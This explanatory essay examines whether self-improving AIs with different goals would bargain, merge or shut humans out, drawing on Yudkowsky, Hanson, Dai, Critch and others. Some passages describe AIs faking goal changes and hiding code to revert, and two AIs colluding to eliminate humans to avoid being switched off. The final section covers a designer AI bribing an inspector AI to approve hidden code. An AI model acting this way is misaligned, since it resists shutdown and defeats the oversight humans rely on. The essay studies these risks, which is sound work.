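# Would a Self-Improving AI Cooperate with Many Equally Capable Agents That Have Different Goals?

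## The question and why it is asked apart from takeoff speed

A self-improving AI is one that can make itself more capable by changing its design, building successors or acquiring more computing power. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Much of the writing since then is about what one such machine would do to humanity. A less common question is what it would do among many other AIs that are as capable as it is but have different goals. Would they make bargains and keep them, combine into one, fight, or each try to outgrow the rest?

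In one hypothetical example, a hundred AIs each hold one percent of all resources (matter, energy and computing power), and no two of them want the same thing. One wants as many paperclips as possible, another wants ever more digits of pi, and another wants to count grains of sand. They are about equally capable, so none can simply overpower the rest. Nobody expects the real world to be this even, but the example is useful because these AIs have no shared purpose and no ruler, so they will cooperate only if cooperating serves each of them.

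Yudkowsky (2013) describes a version with more agents in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If one AI out of a million cooperating AIs shared human values, he reckoned, a millionth of the universe would go to purposes that humans care about. That is a great deal of matter and energy, and people who value each further addition to population or lifespan less than the last would probably consider it most of what there is to gain. Whether a small share is enough therefore depends on what an agent wants.

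### What the AIs want

An agent's goal system is whatever in it determines which outcomes it works towards, and need not involve feelings. It is usually written as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how highly the agent ranks it. To maximize utility on average, the agent takes each possible outcome of an action, multiplies its number by its probability, and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

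Whether an AI would choose war depends partly on how much it values additional resources. Suppose one of the hundred AIs could stake its 1 percent of resources on a war that it has a 1 percent chance of winning, with everything as the prize. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it is indifferent between war and peace, since a 1 percent chance of getting 100 percent averages out at 1 percent. If each extra percent is worth less to it than the last, it prefers peace. Because wars destroy resources, the prize would be less than 100 percent, so even the first kind of AI would prefer peace.

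Very capable AIs might want different things because, on a view that is standard in this literature, capability hardly limits goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

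Yudkowsky argued for the thesis by describing a system that can accurately predict how many paperclips would result from each action open to it. If those predictions control the system's motors, so that it always takes the action with the highest count, the system is a capable agent whose only goal is more paperclips.

The natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and be moved by it. Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent could have all of that and still lack whatever further faculty makes moral facts motivating, if there are such facts. This makes the thesis hard to refute but also fairly modest, because it concerns only which minds are possible. A hundred AIs from similar labs might well turn out more alike than those in the example.

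The hundred AIs would compete for resources even though their goals differ, because almost any goal calls for the same means. An AI that wants to fill space with giant cheesecakes needs matter and energy, and so does one that wants to fill it with happy civilizations. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He counted keeping one's present goals among the shared means, because an agent that lets its final goals drift will later work toward something else. So none of the AIs could count on persuading the others to adopt its goals.

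### Bargaining and enforcement

Suppose two neighbours among the hundred each have a holding of 1, and each decides whether to build weapons. If neither does, each can put its whole holding towards its own goal. If both do, each spends 0.3 on weapons, which deters the other from attacking, and has 0.7 left. If only one does, it spends 0.3 on weapons and seizes 0.6 from the other, ending up with 1.3. The fighting destroys another 0.2 of the victim's holding, leaving it with 0.2.

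Each side does better by arming, whatever its neighbour does. If the neighbour doesn't arm, arming gets it 1.3 instead of 1, and if the neighbour does, arming gets it 0.7 instead of 0.2. So both arm and get 0.7, although both would prefer the 1 they would get if neither armed. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but any numbers in the same order give the same result.

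Going from 0.7 each to 1 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In a 2011 debate transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky made light of the inference that clever agents would always make such improvements. He told the economist Robin Hanson that, by the same logic, there should never be any wars, since both sides could always have done better by spending nothing on attacking each other.

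Two separate things can go wrong. One is bargaining, which means settling which of several mutually beneficial deals to adopt. If the two neighbours disarm, they have 2 between them instead of 1.4, and they need not share the extra 0.6 equally. Splitting the 2 into 1.1 and 0.9, or into 1.25 and 0.75, also leaves both better off than the arms race did.

What each party can hold out for depends on the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no deal. So far that has been 0.7 each. If one of them could build weapons with fewer resources, an arms race might instead leave it with 0.9 and the other with 0.5. Splitting the gain of 0.6 equally would then give them 1.2 and 0.8, so the weaker party's share would fall from 1 to 0.8 without any fighting. This also gives every AI a reason to strengthen its position before talks begin, for instance by building weapons it hopes never to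 use, and the resources used to build them reduce what the talks were supposed to save.

The other problem is enforcement, which means making sure that agents keep a deal they have agreed to. Under a treaty that gives each agent 1, an agent could still get 1.3 by cheating. Inspectors might prevent this, as might a punishment that takes away more than 0.3. Commitment might also work, which means binding oneself now to a later action so that others can rely on it. Bostrom noted an unusual form of commitment that AIs could use, in which an agent might make keeping its earlier promises a final goal and let the others verify that it had done so.

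Solving one problem does not solve the other. Two AIs that can inspect each other perfectly can still fail to agree on how to divide the 0.6, and two AIs that agree on a split immediately can both be planning to cheat.

### Taking growth by itself

The discussion so far has left out takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People tend to confuse takeoff speed with the question of cooperation, perhaps because they associate a fast takeoff with one dominant AI and a slow one with a society of AIs.

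Yudkowsky set out to study only growth. He wanted to know the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI improves when it uses its thinking to get better at thinking, and how much that improvement helps with the next round. He illustrated the possibilities with a nuclear pile, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one, grows steadily if *k* is slightly above one, and explodes if *k* is far above one.

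For AI, the first case is a world where millions of artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one would, because the easy discoveries have already been made. In the second, AIs gradually speed up the whole economy, perhaps until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In the third, the first AI to get sustained returns improves itself enormously before anyone else catches up.

To get at *k*, section 1.2 of the report sets aside questions such as whether monitoring might prevent an intelligence explosion and whether an AI might prefer not to grow as fast as it could. Yudkowsky said he was worried about a round-robin argument, in which someone says that an explosion doesn't matter because monitors will stop it, then, when pressed about the monitors, says that they don't matter because an explosion is impossible. Neither claim gets properly examined this way. He also pointed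 out that nobody has a reason to build an AI that holds itself back unless growth would otherwise be fast, so the unrestrained rate has to be considered first. The section therefore considers a rational agency improving itself as fast as it can, with no obstacles beyond those already in the world.

Yudkowsky chose the word "agency" over "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. He counts the hundred AIs as one agency if they work together perfectly, and as a hundred if they don't. A theory of returns can't determine which is the case, so anyone using one has to assume an answer.

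Cooperation among AIs comes up in footnote 97, long after the section's list, which doesn't mention it by name. The footnote discusses the idea that any sufficiently large mind must split into "bickering components". Yudkowsky considered this outside the report's scope because it concerns what AIs want, but he briefly gave his opinion. Given orthogonality, he saw no reason why a mind's parts must each become selfish, and he thought the idea came from picturing AIs as people. Ant colonies and whole human brains seem to function without such conflict.

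That is a fair answer to the claim that large minds *must* split, but it gives little reason to expect the hundred AIs to cooperate. The parts of a brain carry one genome and the members of an insect colony share a genetic destiny, as Yudkowsky himself noted, but the hundred AIs have no such common interest.

### One project or a whole economy

Section 3.9 describes two extreme forms of an intelligence explosion. In the local one, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their designs differ so much that one AI can hardly use another's improvements. One project then finds a basic algorithmic advance that no other project has. Its AI runs well on more and more hardware while still pursuing a single set of goals, and its abilities rise sharply towards the end. A seven-day lead, trivial until then, now means a large gap in ability. The leading AI can shut down or confine any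 competitor it chooses, and the result is a singleton, a single decision-making agency with effective control of the world.

In the global extreme, there are a great many projects, and the AIs are similar enough to trade ideas and code. Almost all of any one AI's improvement comes from outside it. An AI gains more by selling a discovery to everyone than by hoarding it, much as Stephen King does better by selling a novel than by keeping it. Those who fall behind catch up with little effort, and by the time somebody has solved 90 percent of a hard problem, somebody else has solved 88. Large AIs also lack internal bandwidth, so they break into pieces with local goals. Yudkowsky describes the result as a lot of trade and no global coordination. The hundred AIs could likewise exchange goods every day and still fail to agree on disarmament.

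He stressed that the features in each bundle need not go together. He thought something near the local extreme was most likely, mainly because he expected returns to be large, but he credited Hanson with persuading him that the other extreme was not completely unthinkable.

That concession came out of a long argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, who debated AI growth in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. They later collected the posts together with the 2011 transcript and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The argument was less about how fast growth would be than about how local it would be. Hanson thought it quite likely that the world economy would come to grow much faster, and in 2008 he wrote of a rate two or three orders of magnitude higher within the next century. When a member of the 2011 audience asked what sort of explosion might persuade him, he said that the eventual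 rate of change was not the key issue and that "It's about how local that rate of change might start." Yudkowsky also distinguished whether a vastly faster mind is possible from whether one group would have it to itself.

Hanson's best illustration involved emulations, which are computer models of scanned human brains. If emulations ran twenty times faster than people, but no team could run them more cheaply than the others, the economy would grow faster without any team gaining an advantage.

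The two debaters separated speed from locality, but locality is also distinct from cooperation, which they discussed directly only near the end of the 2008 debate. According to Sotala, Yudkowsky granted for the sake of argument a fast-growing AI economy with no single leader, and said that the AIs as a group might still find it worthwhile to get rid of humans. Hanson answered that the AIs would need to preserve the institutions that kept the peace among themselves. Even with the growth of AI taken as given, they disagreed about what makes agents keep the peace. Yudkowsky thought that much human cooperation rests on honour and group morality, while Hanson thought that large-scale cooperation rests on institutions.

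### Four combinations

The growth rate alone doesn't determine whether the hundred AIs would cooperate. If everyone's resources grow a thousandfold, whether overnight or over a century, each AI still holds one percent. The payoffs in the arms example become 1,300, 1,000, 700 and 200, so each side still does better by arming, and both would still rather that neither had armed. In a faster world a cheat needs less time to do damage, but inspectors also work faster, so enforcement depends on whether they keep pace.

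| | The AIs cooperate | The AIs do not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | All hundred double their resources every month, sell each other improvements and keep their treaties. | All hundred double every month, hide their discoveries and pour the gains into weapons. |
| **Slow growth** | All hundred double every sixteen years and settle disputes in courts that each of them accepts. | All hundred double every sixteen years and spend centuries in an armed standoff. |

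Yudkowsky used sixteen years as the doubling time of the present world economy. The table shows only that all four cases are coherent, not how likely each one is. Hanson's expectations belong near the top left. Human history includes many examples of both bottom cases, sometimes in the same century.

### Where the separation breaks down

Takeoff speed does affect whether the AI has equally capable peers, which the question assumes. Another member of the 2011 audience asked whether a faster rise from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times it would make a local explosion more likely. Hanson and Yudkowsky both said yes, provided all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson explained that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

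In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that his core argument did not require a takeoff within a week and would still hold if it took two years. A commenter replied that the longer the takeoff lasted, the greater the chance that a second AI would take off somewhere else.

Arithmetic supports Hanson's proviso. If one of the hundred AIs gains ten percent on each of the others every month, it will be as large as the other ninety-nine combined after about 48 months. If it doubles relative to each of them every month, it takes less than seven months. Both figures are the same whether the others grow quickly or slowly. A modest growth advantage that lasts will end the society of peers even in a slow world, unless the others copy the advantage, buy it or band together against the leader.

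Whether AIs can remain equally capable by sharing discoveries depends on what there is to discover. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described three technological landscapes. In a smooth landscape, nobody wins outright even if everyone hoards discoveries. In a steeper one, a hoarder pulls ahead as its gains compound, but sharing keeps the competitors close. In a landscape with cliffs, a single discovery gives its finder the option of taking over the world, even if everyone had shared until then. In the steeper landscape, growth can't be considered separately from cooperation, because whether the AIs remain peers depends on their willingness to share. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged in the landscape with cliffs. Hanson replied that a claim so far out of line with every earlier technology needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

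In the most extreme case, the question can't be separated from takeoff speed. Yudkowsky imagined a simple trick that yields superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology five seconds after someone finds it, an example he called too extreme even for himself. A competitor would be unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, and the finder would have every reason to keep it secret. He concluded that sufficiently high returns produce a singleton almost regardless of anything else. The hundred AIs would then become one AI and whatever it chose to leave standing, with no society of peers to ask about. The only exception he allowed was the possibility in footnote 97, that a mind that large might break up into quarrelling parts. Those parts would be a society of peers, and the question would apply to them.

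## The view that AIs would merge their goals and act as one

A society of equally capable AIs could also end by agreement. On this view, AIs with different goals would choose to merge into one AI that pursues a combination of their goals, because this would take fewer resources than continuing to deal with one another.

### Trade or merge

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the case in *trade or merge?*, a short message sent in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. Dai started with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise because managers and employees pursue their own ends at the company's expense and have to be monitored.

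Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought that merging would suit them much better. They could build a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, then give it all their assets and information. The new AI would have no employees with their own goals, so there would be no lasting agency costs. The two AIs would need to check only once, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed average, whereas trading partners have to bargain and police their deals for as long as they trade. Dai thought this check would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running.

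Suppose that two of the hundred AIs, one wanting paperclips and the other wanting digits of pi, have 50 units of resources each. Each uses 10 units to guard against the other and everyone else, which leaves 40 for its goal. If they merge, the merged AI only has to guard against outsiders. If that takes 4 units, it has 96 left, compared with the 80 they had in total before. The merged AI can then merge with a third AI, and so on. Dai tentatively concluded that any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton.

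The conclusion depends on the merged AI having no agency costs of its own. If very large minds tended to split into parts that work against each other, which Yudkowsky doubted, the AIs that merged would have replaced their old agency costs with new ones.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge in this way but can modify themselves. Each could rewrite its own goals so that all of them maximize the same combined utility function. This would work as well as a merger if someone, such as a third party that both sides trust, could verify and enforce the rewriting. When two of the hundred AIs do this, any of the other ninety-eight might serve as the third party. Once the hundred have formed two blocs of fifty, no third party remains, and Dai thought that the process might stop there. This doubt applies less to AIs that can build a new AI together, because both can watch the construction, if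 such a check is feasible.

Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He presented merging as one example of a broader claim, that AIs will probably be able to coordinate more easily and in larger numbers than humans can. He argued that merged AIs would not need laws among themselves, in response to Hanson's hope that AIs would need laws to keep the peace with each other and that humans could live under the same laws.

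He also saw a drawback for AI safety. A corrigible AI, which lets humans shut it down or change how it works, could hardly merge with one that doesn't allow this or allows it in a different way. If ninety of the hundred AIs merged and the other ten could not, because their owners had kept an off switch, the ten would face a single rival with 90 percent of all resources.

### What the merged AI would maximize

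Dai did not argue for the weighted average in his first message. The main argument for it is a theorem from welfare economics that John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi wanted to defend utilitarianism, but the mathematics applies to any group, including AIs designing their successor.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the theorem three conditions, all of which concern gambles with known probabilities:

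- Each member of the group ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- The group as a whole also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one of those members finds it strictly better, so does the group.

If all three hold, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and every weight is positive.

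This holds because, by the third condition, the group's utility for an option can depend only on the members' utilities for it. Each member's utility for a coin toss between two options is the average of their utilities for those options. The group also follows expected utility, so its utility for the toss must be the average of its own two utilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, possibly plus a constant, meets this requirement.

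The mathematician Marcus Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, shows that some weights can be negative if the third condition merely requires the group to be indifferent whenever all its members are. A merged AI could then meet the condition while working against one of its founders. Pivato also states that for the weights to be unique, apart from a common factor, each member must care about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent. The hundred AIs probably meet this requirement, since only one of them cares whether there is one more paperclip.

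The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Nor does it define "equal weights", because, as Greaves explains, an agent's behaviour fixes its utility function only up to scale. An AI that counts paperclips by the dozen acts exactly like one that counts them individually, but its utility numbers are a twelfth as large. If one unit of resources yields either a thousand paperclips or a million digits of pi, a merged AI that gives a paperclip and a digit equal weight will spend all its resources on digits.

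Even with a common scale, the result of a merger depends heavily on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose each founder's utility equals the number of units that go to its goal, and the weights are 0.51 for paperclips and 0.49 for pi. Moving a unit from pi to paperclips loses 0.49 and gains 0.51, so the merged AI spends all 96 units on paperclips. The pi AI would get nothing by merging and 40 units by staying separate, so it refuses to merge.

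Now suppose each founder's utility is the logarithm of the units it gets, so every doubling adds the same utility. An extra unit then adds more utility under whichever goal has fewer units, so with equal weights the merged AI gives 48 to each. More generally, each goal's share of the 96 units equals its share of the total weight.

| Arrangement | Units for paperclips | Units for pi |
|---|---|---|
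| Separate, each spending 10 on guarding | 40 | 40 |
| Merged, linear utilities, weights 51 to 49 | 96 | 0 |
| Merged, logarithmic utilities, equal weights | 48 | 48 |
| Merged, logarithmic utilities, weights 60 to 40 | 57.6 | 38.4 |

The merger in the last row will not happen either, because the pi AI does better with 40. Both founders gain only if the weight is between about 0.42 and 0.58, which gives each of them more than 40. Within that range, each wants the weight that favours it most. Merging therefore saves the resources spent on enforcement, but the AIs still have to bargain. A single bargain replaces many small ones and settles everything the two AIs will ever get, and if they fail to agree, they lose the whole 16 units. Bargaining theory addresses how they might divide those units.

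In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described a problem with a proposal he had made two months earlier. He imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its item takes up at least 60 percent of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and neither does if they fight a ruinous war or take half each. A merged AI that maximized the sum of the two utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed. If both original AIs knew in advance which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.

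A roughly even chance for each would satisfy both. But in standard decision theory a coin toss between two options is never better than both of them, so a merged AI that follows this theory has no reason to toss the coin. Dai inferred that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one, and that the usual idea of rationality was too narrow for agents that act for groups. Greaves reports a related doubt about Harsanyi's second condition. Critics have suggested since the 1960s that rules suited to one person's choices may not suit a ranking made on behalf of many.

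A less drastic solution is for the founders to hand everything to a machine that first tosses a coin and from then on serves only the winner. The loser would then like to back out, but it can't because it has already handed over everything it had. This also works for the two AIs with linear utilities, since an even chance of 96 units is worth 48 to each of them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch assumed a similar device in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), where a jointly owned machine can use a random number to choose a policy at the start and then stick to it. He also suggested changing the founders' utility functions very slightly, so that the best joint policy shifts smoothly as the weights change instead of jumping between extremes.

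### When the founders have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Dai's September message gives an example in which they don't. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2, and the contents of the safe are worth 3 to each. Acting separately, each AI would try its combination, because 90 percent of 3 is 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of only 45 percent. A try would then be worth 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone. Because the two AIs can foresee this, Dai concluded that they would refuse to merge.

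Critch's answer was that the merged AI should keep the parties' beliefs separate instead of averaging them. He considered a machine that two parties build to act for both, and proved that its policy is Pareto optimal only if it meets two conditions. It must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party's goals, and it must give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has observed. In the safe example, this rule lets the machine try both guesses, because each founder expects 2.7 from its own guess.

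*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, the later version by Desai, Critch and Russell, makes each party's current weight proportional to its starting weight times the probability it had given to what actually happened. Suppose the paperclip AI thinks rain tomorrow is 80 percent likely, the pi AI thinks it is 40 percent likely, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, the weights become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it stays dry, they become 0.2 to 0.6, or 1 to 3.

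If both AIs have logarithmic utilities and divide 96 units after the weather is known, the paperclip AI gets 64 units if it rains and 24 if it doesn't, which averages 56 by its own forecast. The pi AI gets 32 if it rains and 72 if it doesn't, which also averages 56 by its own forecast. Both prefer this arrangement to a guaranteed 48, even though the total is still 96. They have in effect bet on the weather, which a merged AI with fixed weights would not let them do.

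Critch used an example about dividing a cake to show that no choice of fixed weights can make up for differing beliefs. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 27. If it always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Any robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum is worse than the bet for at least one of them. When the parties share the same beliefs, they have nothing to bet on, the weights don't change, and Critch's rule reduces to Harsanyi's. Desai and colleagues built a simple agent that follows Critch's rule and observed it settling bets in a small simulated environment.

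The consequences could be severe for a society of AIs. If it rained ten days in a row and each of the two AIs repeated its forecast every day, the weights would reach 1,024 to 1. An AI with a poor model of the world could enter a merger as an equal and end up with almost no say over what the merged AI does. It would have agreed willingly because it expected to win.

The result also has practical limits. Critch assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. He did not show that they would report those beliefs honestly, and he noted that each party has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do without a deal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, added that such a contract helps only if the parties still uphold it after the bets are settled. In Dai's merger the founders have handed over everything, so the losing side has no means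 to resist. But Critch and Russell noted that the parties behind a joint agent usually continue to exist alongside it. A founder that secretly kept something back could reconsider the deal after losing a few bets.

### AIs that change their own goals

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) proposes that AIs might also stay separate and change their own goals to become better partners. The paper accepts Bostrom's point that an agent will normally try to keep its present goals, but argues for an exception when other agents can observe at least part of an AI's utility function and will treat the AI better if that function changes.

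If an AI's partners examine its goal directly, the AI can't get better treatment just by acting like a better partner while keeping its old goal. It has to change the goal, or fake the change well enough to fool agents as clever as itself.

The main example is an alliance between a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer. To create binding trust, each rewrites its utility function to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each expects this to produce more of its own item than if neither had changed. Because their goals are now identical, neither would gain by robbing the other.

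Linear utilities cause trouble here too. If each AI counts the items it values, and a thumbtack always takes slightly less metal than a paperclip, the alliance will make only thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximizer won't object once its goals have changed, so it has to consider this outcome beforehand.

Miller and colleagues extend this danger to a case in which the two allies meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By the allies' current standard, a world with vastly more thumbtacks and no paperclips is better than a war, so they agree. After two voluntary changes to its goals, the first AI opposes the only thing it originally wanted.

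A paperclip maximizer that came to value thumbtacks could have protected itself by adding a rule that it would change its goals again only if the change was also good by its original standard. But that rule makes it a worse partner, because a thumbtack maximizer will not put much trust in an ally that still ranks paperclips above thumbtacks.

Another problem is deception, since an AI's old goal is best served if the AI gains its partners' trust and then changes back. An AI might hide a virus near its own code that restores its former goals years later, without its new self knowing. Its partners would look for such a virus, and so would the altered AI, which would no longer want to revert. Miller and colleagues expected AIs to use resources on this search and on producing evidence of sincerity that is hard to fake. Merging was supposed to remove the need for this kind of enforcement. Dai's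 original proposal partly avoids the problem, because the new AI has no former goals to return to.

Changing its goals can also make an AI a harder bargainer. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one has changed itself so that it can't bear to get less than $80. The other will probably accept $20. If both have changed themselves this way, neither gets anything. In the merger worth 96 units, the paperclip AI could make itself refuse anything below 55, and the pi AI would still gain by accepting the remaining 41. If both insisted on 55, the merger would fail and each would be left with 40.

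With thousands of peers, the effect on goals might be more extreme. Miller and colleagues described a world in which many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, do not coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind. In that world, an AI can always gain a little by moving some weight from its original goal to being an attractive ally or a dangerous enemy, and any AI that refuses loses out to those that make the change. Eventually, nearly all of each survivor's utility function might serve survival, and the functions might become almost the same.

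This would be a convergence of goals without a merger, and the AIs might still come into conflict. AIs that all came to want paperclips could work together to make them, but AIs that each came to want their own survival would still be rivals, even though their utility functions had the same form. Miller and colleagues made this point, and also allowed that the population might settle into a mix of aggressive and passive AIs. The extreme outcome also depends on the AIs failing to coordinate. If they could agree on a limit to how much of their goals they give up, and could catch cheats, they would keep most of what they originally cared about.

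### Minds without a separate utility function

All of these schemes assume that an AI has a utility function it can offer for merging. A neural network need not contain one. Its preferences may be spread through billions of numbers that also encode its knowledge and skills, and there may be no part that could be cut out and averaged with part of another network.

Dai had two replies to this objection. First, AIs don't need to write their utility functions down as formulas if they can find the parts of their networks that serve as utility functions and combine the outputs. Second, if some AIs can't do even that, others with separable goals may be nearly as capable, and would outcompete them by merging. He later said, more loosely, that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. The argument from competition is plausible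 over the long run, but it gives no reason to expect that the first hundred AIs of comparable power would be able to merge. Such competition would also favour AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, over AIs with complicated ones.

Weighted sums can still apply when agents have incomplete preferences. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended the theorem to agents that can't rank every pair of options. They represented each agent by a set of utility functions and found that the group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums. A merged AI with such preferences would have clear instructions in some cases and none in others. But the result still assumes that the agents follow expected utility theory wherever they have a preference, and no one has shown that neural networks in general do.

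In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) drew on how neural networks work to model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent gives high probability to outcomes it tries to bring about. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, which matches how developers train language models to predict text. Lee and colleagues then asked when several such agents can combine into one so that every member's average utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

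A plain weighted average of the members' probability distributions provably can't benefit every member, because averaging amounts to picking one member at random and letting it dictate, which is bad for the others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. It raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

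For example, suppose two agents both give outcome C a probability of 80 percent. One gives A 19 percent and B 1 percent, and the other gives A 1 percent and B 19 percent. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights raises C to about 90 percent and gives A and B about 5 percent each. Both agents' average scores improve, from about −0.54 to −0.51. A plain average would keep C at 80 percent and give A and B 10 percent each, and both scores would fall to about −0.81. The agents gain here because they favour the same outcome.

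Lee and colleagues also constructed sets of agents for which no positive weights benefit everyone, even with logarithmic pooling. So there is no guarantee that agents with different goals can combine in a way that benefits them all. But their calculation covers only goals and leaves out savings such as the 16 units that the paperclip AI and the pi AI save on guarding. If the saving were large enough, two AIs could choose to merge even if pooling their goals would by itself make one of them worse off.

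### How soon AIs could merge

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, has objected to how the merging argument treats the ability to coordinate. He agreed that AIs would eventually coordinate much better than humans, but he expected this ability to grow gradually and to differ between AIs. The AIs that existed when he wrote could not merge at all. He expected that control over AIs would gradually become concentrated in fewer agents, and that people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. He thought that humans would hand over control of the world when AIs coordinated only modestly better than humans do, and that a flawless coalition of AIs was therefore a later problem.

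An ability can grow slowly and still end up very large, so Barnett's objection does little to rule out an eventual singleton. But it matters for how a society of AIs would get there. If the hundred AIs were only slightly better than companies at merging, they would face a choice like the one companies face in Dai's message. A few pairs with simple goals and similar designs might merge early, while the rest kept trading, enforcing contracts and paying for guards.

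## The view that AIs would cooperate with each other and leave humans out

The deals and mergers described so far settle conflicts only between the AIs that take part. Yudkowsky has long argued that humans would be left out, so people could lose everything even if all hundred AIs cooperated perfectly.

Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in footnote 98 of his 2013 report. He thought that computer-based minds would coordinate best by knowing each other's source code, or by each adopting a precisely defined decision theory (a rule for choosing between actions). An AI that knows another's code or rule can work out whether the other will keep its word. Checking a human is much harder, so the AIs would tend to leave humans out of their arrangements unless some AI wanted to include them for their own sake.

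The footnote belongs to a passage about growth, where humans fall behind for a simpler reason. An AI can install a better algorithm as soon as it buys one, but a human brain runs on slow neurons and has no way to install one. Even if AIs could sell improvements to humans, they would probably earn more by selling to other AIs. Yudkowsky compared selling to humans with slipping past the guards into North Korea to open a convenience store, which is possible but a poor investment for anyone who doesn't care about North Koreans.

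Yudkowsky put the point more strongly in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, cited here in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's edition. In point 34, he imagined twenty superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity. He thought the obvious equilibrium was that the twenty would cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

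Point 35 applies this to a safety scheme in which one AI checks another's work. An AI that secretly wants staples designs a nanotechnology system, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the design on behalf of humans. The designer doesn't know what the inspector wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves the design. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve. In a simpler version, the designer's plans include hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman inspector would recognize what the code does even though the humans would not.

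The argument has three premises: AIs can make deals among themselves, humans can't join those deals, and humans have too little to offer for the AIs to include them anyway. Someone could accept one of these and doubt the others.

### Whether AIs would deal with each other

AIs with different goals can both gain from a deal, as in the arms race between neighbours. Yudkowsky and several others debated when this holds in an online discussion. Suppose humans are about to switch off two AIs, which could instead join forces, get rid of the humans and toss a coin to decide which of them gets the universe. If each AI scores 1 for getting the universe and 0 otherwise, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each, while being switched off is worth 0.

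A paperclip maximizer does not object to staples in themselves, so its interests are not exactly opposed to the staple AI's. If they were, the two would have no reason to join forces, because the paperclip AI would score −1 whenever the staple AI won, and the toss would average 0, no better than being switched off.

This gives the AIs a motive to make a deal but doesn't show that they could. The engineer Eric Drexler, who favours using many AIs to check each other, told Yudkowsky that ruling out a promising approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof, and that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include one that betrayed the others. He also accepted that people might get fairly weak AIs not to cooperate with each other, but doubted that such AIs could do anything to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six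 months later. Drexler thought they could, by helping people design and build strong defences before the stronger AIs arrived.

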